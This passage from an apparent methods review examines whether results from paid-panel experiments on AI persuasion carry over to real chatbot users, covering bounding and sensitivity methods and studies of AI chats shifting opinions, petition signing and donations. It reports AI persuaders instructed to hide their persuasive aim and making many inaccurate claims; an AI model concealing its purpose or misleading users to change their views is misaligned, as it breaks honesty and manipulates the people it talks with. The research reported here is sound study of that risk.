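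Measuring more traits does not reveal the effect on kinds of people the study left out, according to Huang (2024) in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*. The paper uses the example of an experiment in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to poor and unemployed young adults, all of whom had filled out an application and passed a screening. Even if the researchers had measured initiative perfectly, they would have had data only on people with enough initiative to apply, and the effect on everyone else would still be unknown. Panel studies have the same problem because every participant is willing to talk to an AI for money.

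Write $p$ for the share of users who have no counterpart in the panel, $\tau_{in}$ for the average effect on users who do have one, and $\tau_{out}$ for the effect on those who don't. The average effect across all users is

$$\tau^* = (1-p)\,\tau_{in} + p\,\tau_{out},$$

so a researcher who reports $\tau_{in}$ is wrong by $p(\tau_{out} - \tau_{in})$. The error is small if the missing group is small or responds much like everyone else.

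Suppose that 98% of users resemble the panel, that the effect on them is 5 points, and that nobody knows anything about the other 2%. On a 100-point scale a conversation can move a person by at most 100 points in either direction. The overall average must therefore lie between

$$0.98 \times 5 - 0.02 \times 100 = 2.9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.98 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 100 = 6.9.$$

This is a Manski-style bound, after the economist Charles Manski, who developed the approach. The researcher fills in whatever is missing with the lowest and then the highest values it could take, and reports the range. The effect is then "partially identified", which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it down only to a range. (In practice the 5 points would have a margin of error too, and the range would be somewhat wider.)

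Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions or facts about the missing users.

| What researchers know or assume about the missing 2% | Effect on them | Average effect on all users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 to 100 | 2.9 to 6.9 |
| Their average rating without the persuasive chat is 50 | −50 to 50 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Nobody moves away from the AI's position | 0 to 100 | 4.9 to 6.9 |
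| The effect is at most three times the panel's, in either direction | −15 to 15 | 4.6 to 5.2 |

If nothing is known about how the missing group responds, the possible range for the average effect still excludes zero when that group makes up 2% of users. The range includes zero once the group exceeds about 4.8% of users, and at 10% it runs from −5.5 to 14.5 points.

The panel gives no information about the missing group itself. Suppose the conversation moves these users by 40 points. The overall average is then 5.7 points, close to the panel's 5, but in a system with ten million users, the missing group would be 200,000 people whose views had moved by 40 points. A developer can therefore defend a statement about the average user while knowing nothing about a small group, but cannot give a guarantee that covers each group.

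Researchers can restrict the target population, claiming the result only for users who have counterparts in the panel. This is legitimate as long as they state the restriction. For a chatbot, the restricted claim leaves out minors and people in crisis, the users many people would ask about first.

Huang finds Manski-style bounds too wide to be much use when the missing share is large, and proposes a sensitivity analysis instead. A sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. The two main parameters in Huang's version are the share of the target population that is missing and the share of the variation in people's treatment effects that being in the missing group explains. The "overlap robustness value" is the smallest value that, when assigned to both shares, reduces the average effect to zero.

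In the Uganda experiment, the grant raised vocational training by 337 hours. After reweighting to the population of northern Uganda, the estimate was 207 hours, with a robustness value of 0.37. To cancel the effect, 37% of the population would have to be missing from the experiment, and being missing would have to explain 37% of the variation in effects. For cash earnings, the robustness value was 0.18, and reweighting had already halved the estimate, leaving it about as large as its standard error.

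This summary has two weaknesses that matter for AI persuasion. Huang warns that it does not cover a small missing group with a drastically different effect, and people in crisis may be such a group. It also depends on how much effects vary among the participants, which researchers cannot observe directly, so Huang uses an upper limit calculated from the spread of outcomes in each condition. A very uniform sample will tend to look robust on this measure, but Huang points out that recruiting one also leaves more of the target population without counterparts in the sample.

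### Effect modifiers that nobody measured

Overlap can hold perfectly and reweighting still fail, if people respond differently because of something the researchers did not record. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the resulting error is a product of two numbers:

$$\text{bias} = \text{moderation strength} \times \text{moderator imbalance}.$$

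Moderation strength is how much the hidden trait changes the treatment effect. Imbalance is how much the trait's average differs between the study and the target population once the researchers have adjusted for everything they measured.

In the earlier example of heavy reliance on chatbots, the moderation strength is 12 − 4 = 8 points and the imbalance is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Their product, 2.4 points, is the gap between the panel's average effect of 4.8 points and the users' average effect of 7.2 points.

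A researcher who never asked about reliance doesn't know how much it changes the effect or how much the share of heavy reliers differs between the panel and users, but may be willing to set an upper limit on each. If reliance changes the effect by at most 10 points and the shares differ by at most 40 percentage points, the bias is at most 4 points in either direction. With a panel estimate of 4.8 points, the effect on users then lies between 0.8 and 8.8 points, so it is positive but its size is very uncertain. The bias would have to reach 4.8 points to bring the effect down to zero, which would happen, for instance, if reliance changed the effect by 12 points and the shares differed by 40 percentage points.

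Researchers can easily choose ceilings like these to suit their preferences. Asiaee and colleagues therefore restate both quantities as shares of variation, from 0 to 1, so that researchers can compare the hidden trait with measured ones. For instance, people who study persuasion could at least debate whether an unmeasured trait is likely to matter more than initial disagreement with the stance did in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

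Sometimes the trial records a modifier of the effect but the data on the target population do not. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016) treat this case separately in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects*. In their example, the modifier was a cigarette addiction score, which the national survey describing the target did not include. Loneliness is likely to be a similar case for chatbots. A panel study can estimate how strongly it modifies the effect, and researchers then have to guess only its level among users.

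All of these calculations rest on assumptions. The formula of Asiaee and colleagues assumes that the effect changes linearly with the hidden trait, and that also measuring this trait would make the study and target populations comparable. The result is also an average. If 2% of users have a trait that no panel member has, the imbalance is only 0.02, so even a very large effect on those users barely changes the result.

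Researchers can study how large hidden differences tend to be when many sites have run the same experiment. They reweight one site's participants to match another site's on measured traits, then check how well the reweighted result predicts what the second site found. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) made such comparisons with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. After reweighting, the 95% confidence intervals contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time. Adjusting for measured traits was therefore not enough, even between sites that had deliberately tested the same hypotheses. The paper also cites welfare-to-work trials in which measured differences explained less than 10% of the discrepancy.

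They also found, more hopefully, that the unmeasured difference between two sites was often no larger than the measured one when both were expressed on a standardised scale. Where this holds, researchers can widen their intervals according to the measured difference. The intervals would widen only a little for two panels with nearly the same mix of ages and prior opinions, and much more for two very different panels.

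However, the pattern did not hold where the recruitment method changed between sites. This exception applies here, because a paid panel and the users of a released chatbot differ mainly in how people came to be in each group. The work of Jin and colleagues is decent evidence that visible differences between two Prolific samples are a guide to the hidden ones, but it does not support the same inference between a Prolific sample and chatbot users.

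### A different treatment or a different setting

Reweighting a panel to match users' traits cannot correct for differences in the conversations themselves. Even if a panel member and a user are identical in every trait, the panel member talks to an AI instructed to argue for a stance, while the user asks their own questions of an AI with no such instruction.

Building on Campbell and Stanley's list, the political methodologists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman distinguish population, treatment, outcome and context validity. Context means the place, time and institutions around the study. Reweighting is best suited to population validity. For treatments and outcomes, Egami and Hartman know of no general way to adjust results afterward without very strong assumptions, so they advise researchers to design experiments whose treatments and outcomes are as close as possible to the real ones.

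The same variable can belong to population or to context, depending on whether it varies within the experiment. If some participants live in countries with compulsory voting and others do not, researchers can estimate the effect for each group and reweight. If all of them live in Britain, voting law is part of the context, and researchers cannot learn from the experiment what would happen under a different law.

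Running experiments in several contexts solves this problem only slowly. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, explain why with an example of two sites that differ in two respects. In a version adapted to persuasion, with invented numbers, one study assigns the topic and uses a single chat, while a second lets people choose the topic and gives them a month of chats. The effect is 6 points larger in the second. A developer wants to know the effect of a single chat on a topic the user chose. The two studies can't show this, because the choice of topic might account for all 6 points or none of them, or it might add 10 while the extra chats take away 4.

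Recruiting more participants for either study makes the estimate of the 6-point difference more precise, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each change. Assuming a limit on the size of each change's effect can narrow this down. If neither change can shift the effect by more than 5 points, the extra chats account for at most 5 of the 6 points, so choosing the topic must add between 1 and 5.

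Boyarsky and colleagues tested this approach on seven experiments with microcredit (small loans to poor households). They set one country aside, predicted the effect on household revenues there from the other six, and then looked at the actual result. The lending programmes differed in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Including the squares and products of these features, there were nine terms to estimate. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine terms remained undetermined however many households took part.

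They added three restrictions in turn. The first capped the size of every coefficient. The second assumed that access to credit does not become more valuable when credit gets more expensive. The third, called effect hierarchy, required every squared or combined term to matter no more than any single characteristic by itself.

| | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the experiment they had set aside | 79.8 | 80.9 |
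| Predicted range under all three restrictions | 37.1 to 127.3 | −1,653.1 to 4,763.4 |
| Share of the country's difference from the average source country that lay outside the variation among the sources | 46% | 89% |

The prediction for Bosnia is less secure than it looks. Before the third restriction was added, the range was almost 50 times as wide. Using a milder version of that restriction, which compares each combined term only with its own components, left the sign of the effect undetermined, as did removing any one of the six source countries. The range in the table also excludes sampling error; including it gave limits of roughly −1,070 and 1,407. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for estimation, no set of coefficients satisfied both the data and the restrictions. For Morocco, whose true effect was almost the same, the range was too wide to use, which was at least a correct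 warning.

Persuasion experiments that all pay their participants and all consist of one short chat cannot show whether payment or duration changes the persuasive effect. The microcredit data contained some information about interest rates and loan sizes because the lending programmes differed in both.

### Settling for the sign

Researchers may still be able to infer the direction of an effect in the target population when they can't determine its size. Egami and Hartman propose a test for this that requires deliberate variation, for example in topics, countries or ways of measuring opinion. It also requires a range assumption, which is that the effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest of the effects under study. If all of those effects are positive, then under this assumption the effect in the target population is positive too.

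Noisy data make it hard to show that every effect is positive, so the test establishes a minimum number that are. Researchers calculate a one-sided p-value for each of the $K$ effects, which is the probability of a result at least this positive if the true effect were zero. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the $r$-th by $K - r + 1$, raising any product that is smaller than the one before it to match it. A small $r$-th product is evidence that at least $r$ of the effects are positive.

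Four persuasion experiments might have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300. Multiplying these by 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively gives 0.016, 0.036, 0.040 and 0.300. At the usual threshold of 0.05, these results are evidence that at least three of the four effects are positive, but not that all four are. Strictly, the range assumption then no longer determines the sign of the effect in the target population, which might resemble the fourth experiment. Egami and Hartman treat the number of effects supported by the test as a measure of how far a finding generalises. They applied the test to experiments in the United States and Denmark on how partisans assign credit for the economy. The estimates that passed with the predicted sign were 11 of 12 among opposition supporters and 8 of 12 among government supporters.

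For AI persuasion, the range assumption is plausible if experiments have covered a wide selection of British policy issues and the target is another such issue. It is much less plausible if the target is a year of daily use, whose effect may be larger or smaller than that of every short chat studied. The test is also better suited to showing that a system persuades than to showing that it doesn't. A developer who wants to rule out a large effect needs an upper limit on its size, which the sign alone does not give.

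## Experiments in which paid participants talk with an AI

Several teams have found in large randomised experiments that a short conversation with an AI instructed to persuade changes the opinions paid participants report. The size of the change depends heavily on the issue, the outcome measured, the model and its instructions, with estimates ranging from about two points to more than twenty.

### How far one conversation moves opinion

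The largest body of data comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which British participants held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models about 707 political stances. Conversation was considerably more persuasive than written text. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model shifted it by about 9. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. But in a US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so conversation may not always increase persuasion.

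Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,306 Americans from Prolific and CloudResearch before the 2024 election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one candidate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump AI.

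In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the shifts averaged about ten points. The same team also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points, but each group had only 49 to 107 people.

Part of the spread in these numbers comes from how researchers calculate them. The American election experiment had no neutral chat, so the researchers compared the two AIs with each other and participants' answers with their own earlier ones. People who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and 2.1 points more likely than they had been before the chat. The first figure is larger because it also includes the pro-Trump AI's effect on the people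 who talked to it.

The size of a reported effect also depends on the scale used. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people through Prolific for two experiments and measured the share who agreed with the AI's side afterwards. In the first experiment, AI chats raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6. This measure counts a person who moves from "neither" to "somewhat agree" but not one who moves from strong to mild disagreement. A 20-point rise in the share who agree can therefore come from an average shift of much less than 20 points on a 0–100 scale.

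### Models, training and instructions

The experiments are most useful for comparing systems, because the participants, issues and payment are the same for each system. In the 2025 British data, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. Post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points.

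Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's belief. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It added only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of leading commercial models. Giving the AI personal information about the participant, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points.

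Instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best of eight persuasion strategies. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Across conditions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. The extra claims were often wrong. When told to supply facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts.

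However, making inaccurate claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the team told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The team estimates that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

Chen and colleagues reused the same information prompt and found no overall advantage. It made some models more persuasive and others much less so. The table gives the effects from their second experiment, in November 2025, in which every AI argued against the participant's position.

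| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | **20.3** |
| GPT-5 | **20.4** | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

(Effects are percentage points of participants who came to agree with the AI.)

Averaged over both prompts, Claude ranks first and Grok last. Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as stable, but GPT-5 comes first under one prompt and last under the other. The figures pool two issues and two directions of argument, and their standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so small gaps mean little. GPT-5's drop between prompts is harder to dismiss because GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop of the same kind in the first experiment. A measurement of persuasiveness under a single prompt applies to the model and prompt together, and other users of the model may write different prompts.

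The transcripts suggest one explanation. When told only to persuade, GPT-5 urged people to act outside the chat, for instance by calling a representative, far more than other models did, and opinions changed more in chats with more of this urging. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. These are correlations within conversations, and a model may well urge action mainly when it has already persuaded the person.

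### AI and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The gap was Hedges' $g = 0.02$ in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the AI and human averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Because it compares AI with humans, it doesn't measure how much either persuaded participants.

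The studies' estimates varied widely around the average. Their $I^2$, the share of variation between estimates that goes beyond chance, was 76%. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether this variation was explained by the type of model, the subject, or whether participants had a conversation or read one message. None of the three explained it alone, but a regression that included all three accounted for 82% of it. In that regression, single messages had an effect 0.49 standard deviations smaller than conversations, while a simple comparison of the two had shown a gap of 0.05.

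The larger figure is fragile. The regression estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn of overfitting. Every estimate for a Claude model comes from a conversation, every estimate for the GPT-3 generation comes from a single message, and no study had people converse about health. Separating the effects of format, model and subject therefore requires assuming that they simply add together. The studies also measured different outcomes, from quiz answers to participants' own ratings of how effective a message was.

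In experiments since then, AI has clearly outperformed human persuaders. In the 2026 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders had strong incentives. Some had got through a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers. Others were debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

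| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This also helps reconcile the new results with the meta-analysis, in which most estimates came from single messages by older models that had no chance to make so many claims.

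Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising. A 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for in-state tuition raised support by 13.5 points, and the AI raised it by 20.3 points. An AI chat takes longer than an advert, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the persuader from the effect of the time spent.

For the minimum wage, a fault in the survey replaced the human video with a blank page, and the team had to borrow a benchmark from an earlier experiment on Prolific, in which an advert had an effect of 9.7 points. The two samples differed only slightly on the ten traits measured in both. Even so, reweighting the earlier participants to match the new ones cut the estimate to 5.9 points. The AI's 13.6 beats either figure, but a drop of nearly two-fifths between two samples from the same service is a warning about carrying effects any further. (The reported standard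 error halved too, which is odd, since weighting usually makes estimates noisier.)

### Opinions and actions

Almost all of these results concern what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, while a control group had a neutral chat. Everyone then had the chance to sign by entering their name and email address on the petition's website and agreeing to receive updates. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps as having signed.

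In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and led people to give away an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus. In the second, with 9,950 participants and different instructions for the AI, it raised signing by 19.7 points. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, more than three times the 6.6% that professional canvassers achieved. AI can evidently get paid participants to take small actions as well as change the opinions they report.

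The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

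This is a correlation between conditions, so it doesn't show whether a person whose attitude changes becomes more likely to act. Someone who is persuaded to support a petition may well be more likely to sign it. But the result undermines the inference that a model that changes attitudes more than another will also get more people to act.

The correlations are also imprecise because there are so few conditions. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderately strong relationship could still exist. Noise in each condition's estimates would also make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

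The information prompt provides better evidence, because it did better than other prompts at changing attitudes but worse at getting signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, giving facts was the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the AI mix all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Conditions in which participants felt they had learned more also had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations with signing were slightly negative.

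Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election experiment. Candidate preferences changed mostly among the other side's voters, whereas a candidate's own supporters became about two points more likely to say they would vote.

An effect on attitudes is still good evidence that a system can influence people, but it is poor evidence about which of two systems will influence behaviour more. This limits what can be concluded from the British experiments of 2025, whose findings on model size, training and information all come from attitude scales. A null result on attitudes is even weaker evidence about behaviour. Some of the eight strategies had no significant effect on attitudes, yet every one of them raised signing by at least 16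 points. A developer who measured only attitudes would have judged those strategies harmless and missed that the AI had prompted existing supporters to act.

The signing effects also leave some doubt about how much the AI's skill contributed. All eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of each other, as one would expect if the effects came mostly from people spending several minutes on a cause and then hearing a request. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage matters more than choosing the right technique. The Save the Children experiment suggests that skill did contribute, since the canvassers also had several minutes and made the same request.

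### What participants know about the AI's purpose

In most of these experiments the AI concealed its aim. In the petition study, the AI had instructions not to reveal that its aim was to persuade. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and did not tell them what it had really been doing until afterwards.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same chatbot with different amounts of warning. The experiment ran in late July 2026, days before European Union rules began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It used 60 of the issues on which the 2025 experiments had found strong effects.

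Support for the AI's position rose by 12.6 points in a group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. For a third group, the card with the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which told it what stance to argue for, what method to use and that it must hide its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

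The label made no difference, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been. Tomaino has found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. If so, the panel estimates already include the effect of that reluctance, since nearly everyone recognised the AI. The reluctance may not change how persuasive the conversation is by much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which dialogue was similarly persuasive whether participants thought their partner was an AI or a human.

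Participants who had read the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label and did not leave early. The researchers measured all this after the final opinion rating, so the results are consistent with wariness reducing the effect but do not prove that it did.

The experiment had no neutral chat, which complicates the claim that disclosure halves persuasion. The gap of nearly seven points between the groups is a sound causal estimate. But the 6.3-point rise that remained with disclosure is a before-and-after change, part of which might have happened without persuasion. If two points of the rise would have happened anyway, disclosure cut the true effect by well over half, from 10.6 points to 4.3. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the card. All three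 groups had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself.

How large a panel effect would be in a deployed system therefore depends on what users believe the system is for. Users who think an assistant is impartial resemble the participants who saw no instructions, while users contacted by an obvious campaign chatbot may be closer to those who saw them. Even so, the effect was still more than 12 points when participants were given only the campaign framing.

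### Paid attention, one session and an assigned topic

Random assignment establishes how the chat affected the people who had it, but not how much that effect depended on the conditions they shared. All of them were paid, and with few exceptions they took part in a single session on a topic the researchers chose. Lin and colleagues let American participants pick the issue they cared about most, but still chose the election and which candidate the AI would argue for.

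In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked about dropout, since the participants who stay may be the ones who like talking to AI. Dropout was low, about 6% in the American experiment, and did not differ detectably between the groups, so it cannot explain the difference between the two AIs. Low dropout does not answer another referee's objection, which was about people who would never have signed up.

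The disclosure experiment has the same gap, because participants had to complete two rounds of chat whatever they read on the card. Outside a survey, a person who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them can close the window, so disclosure might reduce a campaign's total influence by much more than half.

Holding attention fixed could also distort the comparisons between systems, which are otherwise the most secure results. An AI that sends 294 words at a time has an advantage over a terse one if people read all of them, as many paid participants probably do. A user who skims the first few lines would see roughly what participants saw from the AI that researchers limited to messages of human length, which was about four points less persuasive. A panel experiment would have to vary attention as well to test whether the wordiest models would keep their lead among people with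 no obligation to read closely.

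## Comparisons across samples, countries and topics

Most participants in AI persuasion experiments have been British or American adults who take surveys for money. Repeating an experiment with different people shows whether the results depend on who takes part, at least among the kinds of people who can be recruited. Social scientists made such comparisons with survey experiments long before they studied chatbots.

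### The WEIRD critique

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They argued that the results of psychological experiments vary substantially between populations and that WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of the range, which makes them a poor basis for conclusions about humans in general.

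They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Narrow sampling does no harm if everyone responds alike, so they argue mainly from comparisons between societies.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Researchers tested people in 16 societies to measure how much longer one line had to be before they judged the two equal. For American undergraduates it had to be about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. Societies also differ in the dictator game, in which one player divides real money with a stranger who has no say. American adults gave away nearly twice as much on average as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

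Henrich and colleagues expect humans to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers cannot tell which parts are shared by studying only WEIRD people. They take no position on whether differences between societies come from culture, environment or genes.

This evidence covers both levels and effects. The average gift in the dictator game is a level, like the average rating of a policy before a chat, and populations can differ in levels without differing in effects. The Müller-Lyer result is closer to a treatment effect, because the societies differ in how far the arrowheads shift what people see. It shows that an effect can be strong in one population and absent in another, but Henrich and colleagues did not review studies of persuasion.

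In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggest that results in economic games may vary because people interpret the situation differently, rather than because of deep psychological differences. The same could happen with chatbots. Someone who has never taken an online survey might think the AI is an official adviser, while a regular Prolific participant might assume it is part of a study, so the two would effectively receive different treatments.

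### Survey experiments on Mechanical Turk and national samples

In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock (2018) repeated 12 experiments that other researchers had run mostly on national samples of Americans. The experiments tested whether opinions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and free trade would shift, mainly by changing how a text framed the issue or what information it gave. The typical effect was about 0.2 standard deviations.

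The 12 experiments produced 40 pairs of effects, which had a correlation of 0.85 between the original samples and Mechanical Turk. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original samples, 18 were significant again, all in the same direction as before. Two earlier sets of comparisons had correlations of 0.75 and 0.41. The lower correlation came from experiments whose designers expected different groups to respond differently.

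Effects in two samples can be perfectly correlated and still differ in size, as they would if every effect on Mechanical Turk were exactly twice the national one. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) used 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses to estimate slopes, which do compare sizes. A slope of 1 means that a one-point difference between effects on Mechanical Turk goes with a one-point difference in the national samples. The slopes for 16 subgroups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60, ran from 0.71 to 1.01, and all but one of the 95% intervals included 1. Most of the slopes are a little below 1, so Mechanical Turk may exaggerate effects slightly.

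Coppock and McClellan (2019) found similar agreement with American benchmarks on Lucid, another source of online participants, except for a set of messages meant to dispel the "death panel" rumour about the Affordable Care Act. That exception deserves some weight because correcting a false belief is much closer to what AI persuaders do than rewording a question about free trade.

These comparisons are good evidence that the unusual demographics of online panels matter less than critics assumed, at least for short political messages shown to Americans. But the national samples also consist of people who agree to answer surveys, so both they and the online panels leave out anyone who would never take one. Coppock notes that response rates to American polls had fallen to about 9%.

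### When agreement between samples licenses transport

Suppose two samples, A and B, contain the same kinds of people $g$ in different shares, $p_g^A$ and $p_g^B$, and that each kind responds alike in both. The difference between their average effects is then

$$\tau_A - \tau_B = \sum_g \left(p_g^A - p_g^B\right)\tau_g.$$

The difference between the average effects in A and B can be zero because the effect $\tau_g$ is the same for everyone, because the samples have the same mix of traits that modify the effect, or because several differences cancel. If everyone responds alike, the result should hold for a third population too. In the other two cases, we can't use the agreement between A and B to predict the effect in a population with a different mix of those traits.

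The average effect of a conversation can be the same in two samples and still differ among the users of an AI system. For example, suppose a conversation moves lonely people by 14 points and everyone else by 4. If a tenth of both Prolific members and national survey respondents are lonely, the average effect is 5 points in both samples. If half the users of a companion chatbot are lonely, the average effect among them is 9 points.

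Coppock and two colleagues tested which explanation accounts for the agreement they observed. If the effect really varied between subgroups, the subgroups that responded most in the original experiment should usually have responded most on Mechanical Turk too, but they mostly did not. Subgroup effects clustered around the average in each sample, and the remaining variation looked like noise. The researchers concluded that the samples agree mainly because people respond similarly.

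Coppock's solo paper supports the same explanation with a test for variation in individual responses, whatever trait causes it. The test found variation in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original experiments and 8 of 40 on Mechanical Turk. Coppock first estimated that the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a spread of 0.2 standard deviations in people's responses, but lowered this to about 60% in later *Errata*. For a spread of 0.1, the estimate fell from 60% to about 15%.

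The correction matters because the average effect was only about 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 points on a rating scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the spread in individual responses were as large as that average, the test would miss it about two times in five. The Mechanical Turk samples were generally larger than the originals, which may be why more of them showed variation.

Coppock and colleagues compared subgroups by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, but not by loneliness, mental health or reliance on AI. Although they split each trait into two or three broad categories, 59 of 393 subgroup comparisons between the samples were significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. They doubt that unmeasured traits matter much when measured ones matter so little. Their doubt is reasonable for a reworded question about trade, but less convincing for a 15-minute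 conversation that adapts to the person.

Responses to AI conversations have already varied more visibly than responses in older survey experiments. In the 2025 British experiments, participants who initially disagreed moved much further than the average participant. Researchers therefore cannot assume from the older experiments that different groups respond equally to chatbots. They would have to test the same AI conversation on samples that differ in the traits they worry about.

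### Variation between sites in Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and many collaborators, 2018) reports a much broader test. Laboratories retested 28 psychological findings in 125 samples totaling 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Each sample received about half of the studies.

Results varied between samples more than chance would explain for 11 of the 28 findings. The variation was usually small. Tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, exceeded 0.20 for only one finding. Differences between more and less WEIRD countries were also small. Klein and colleagues conclude that an effect's size depended more on which effect they were studying than on where they studied it.

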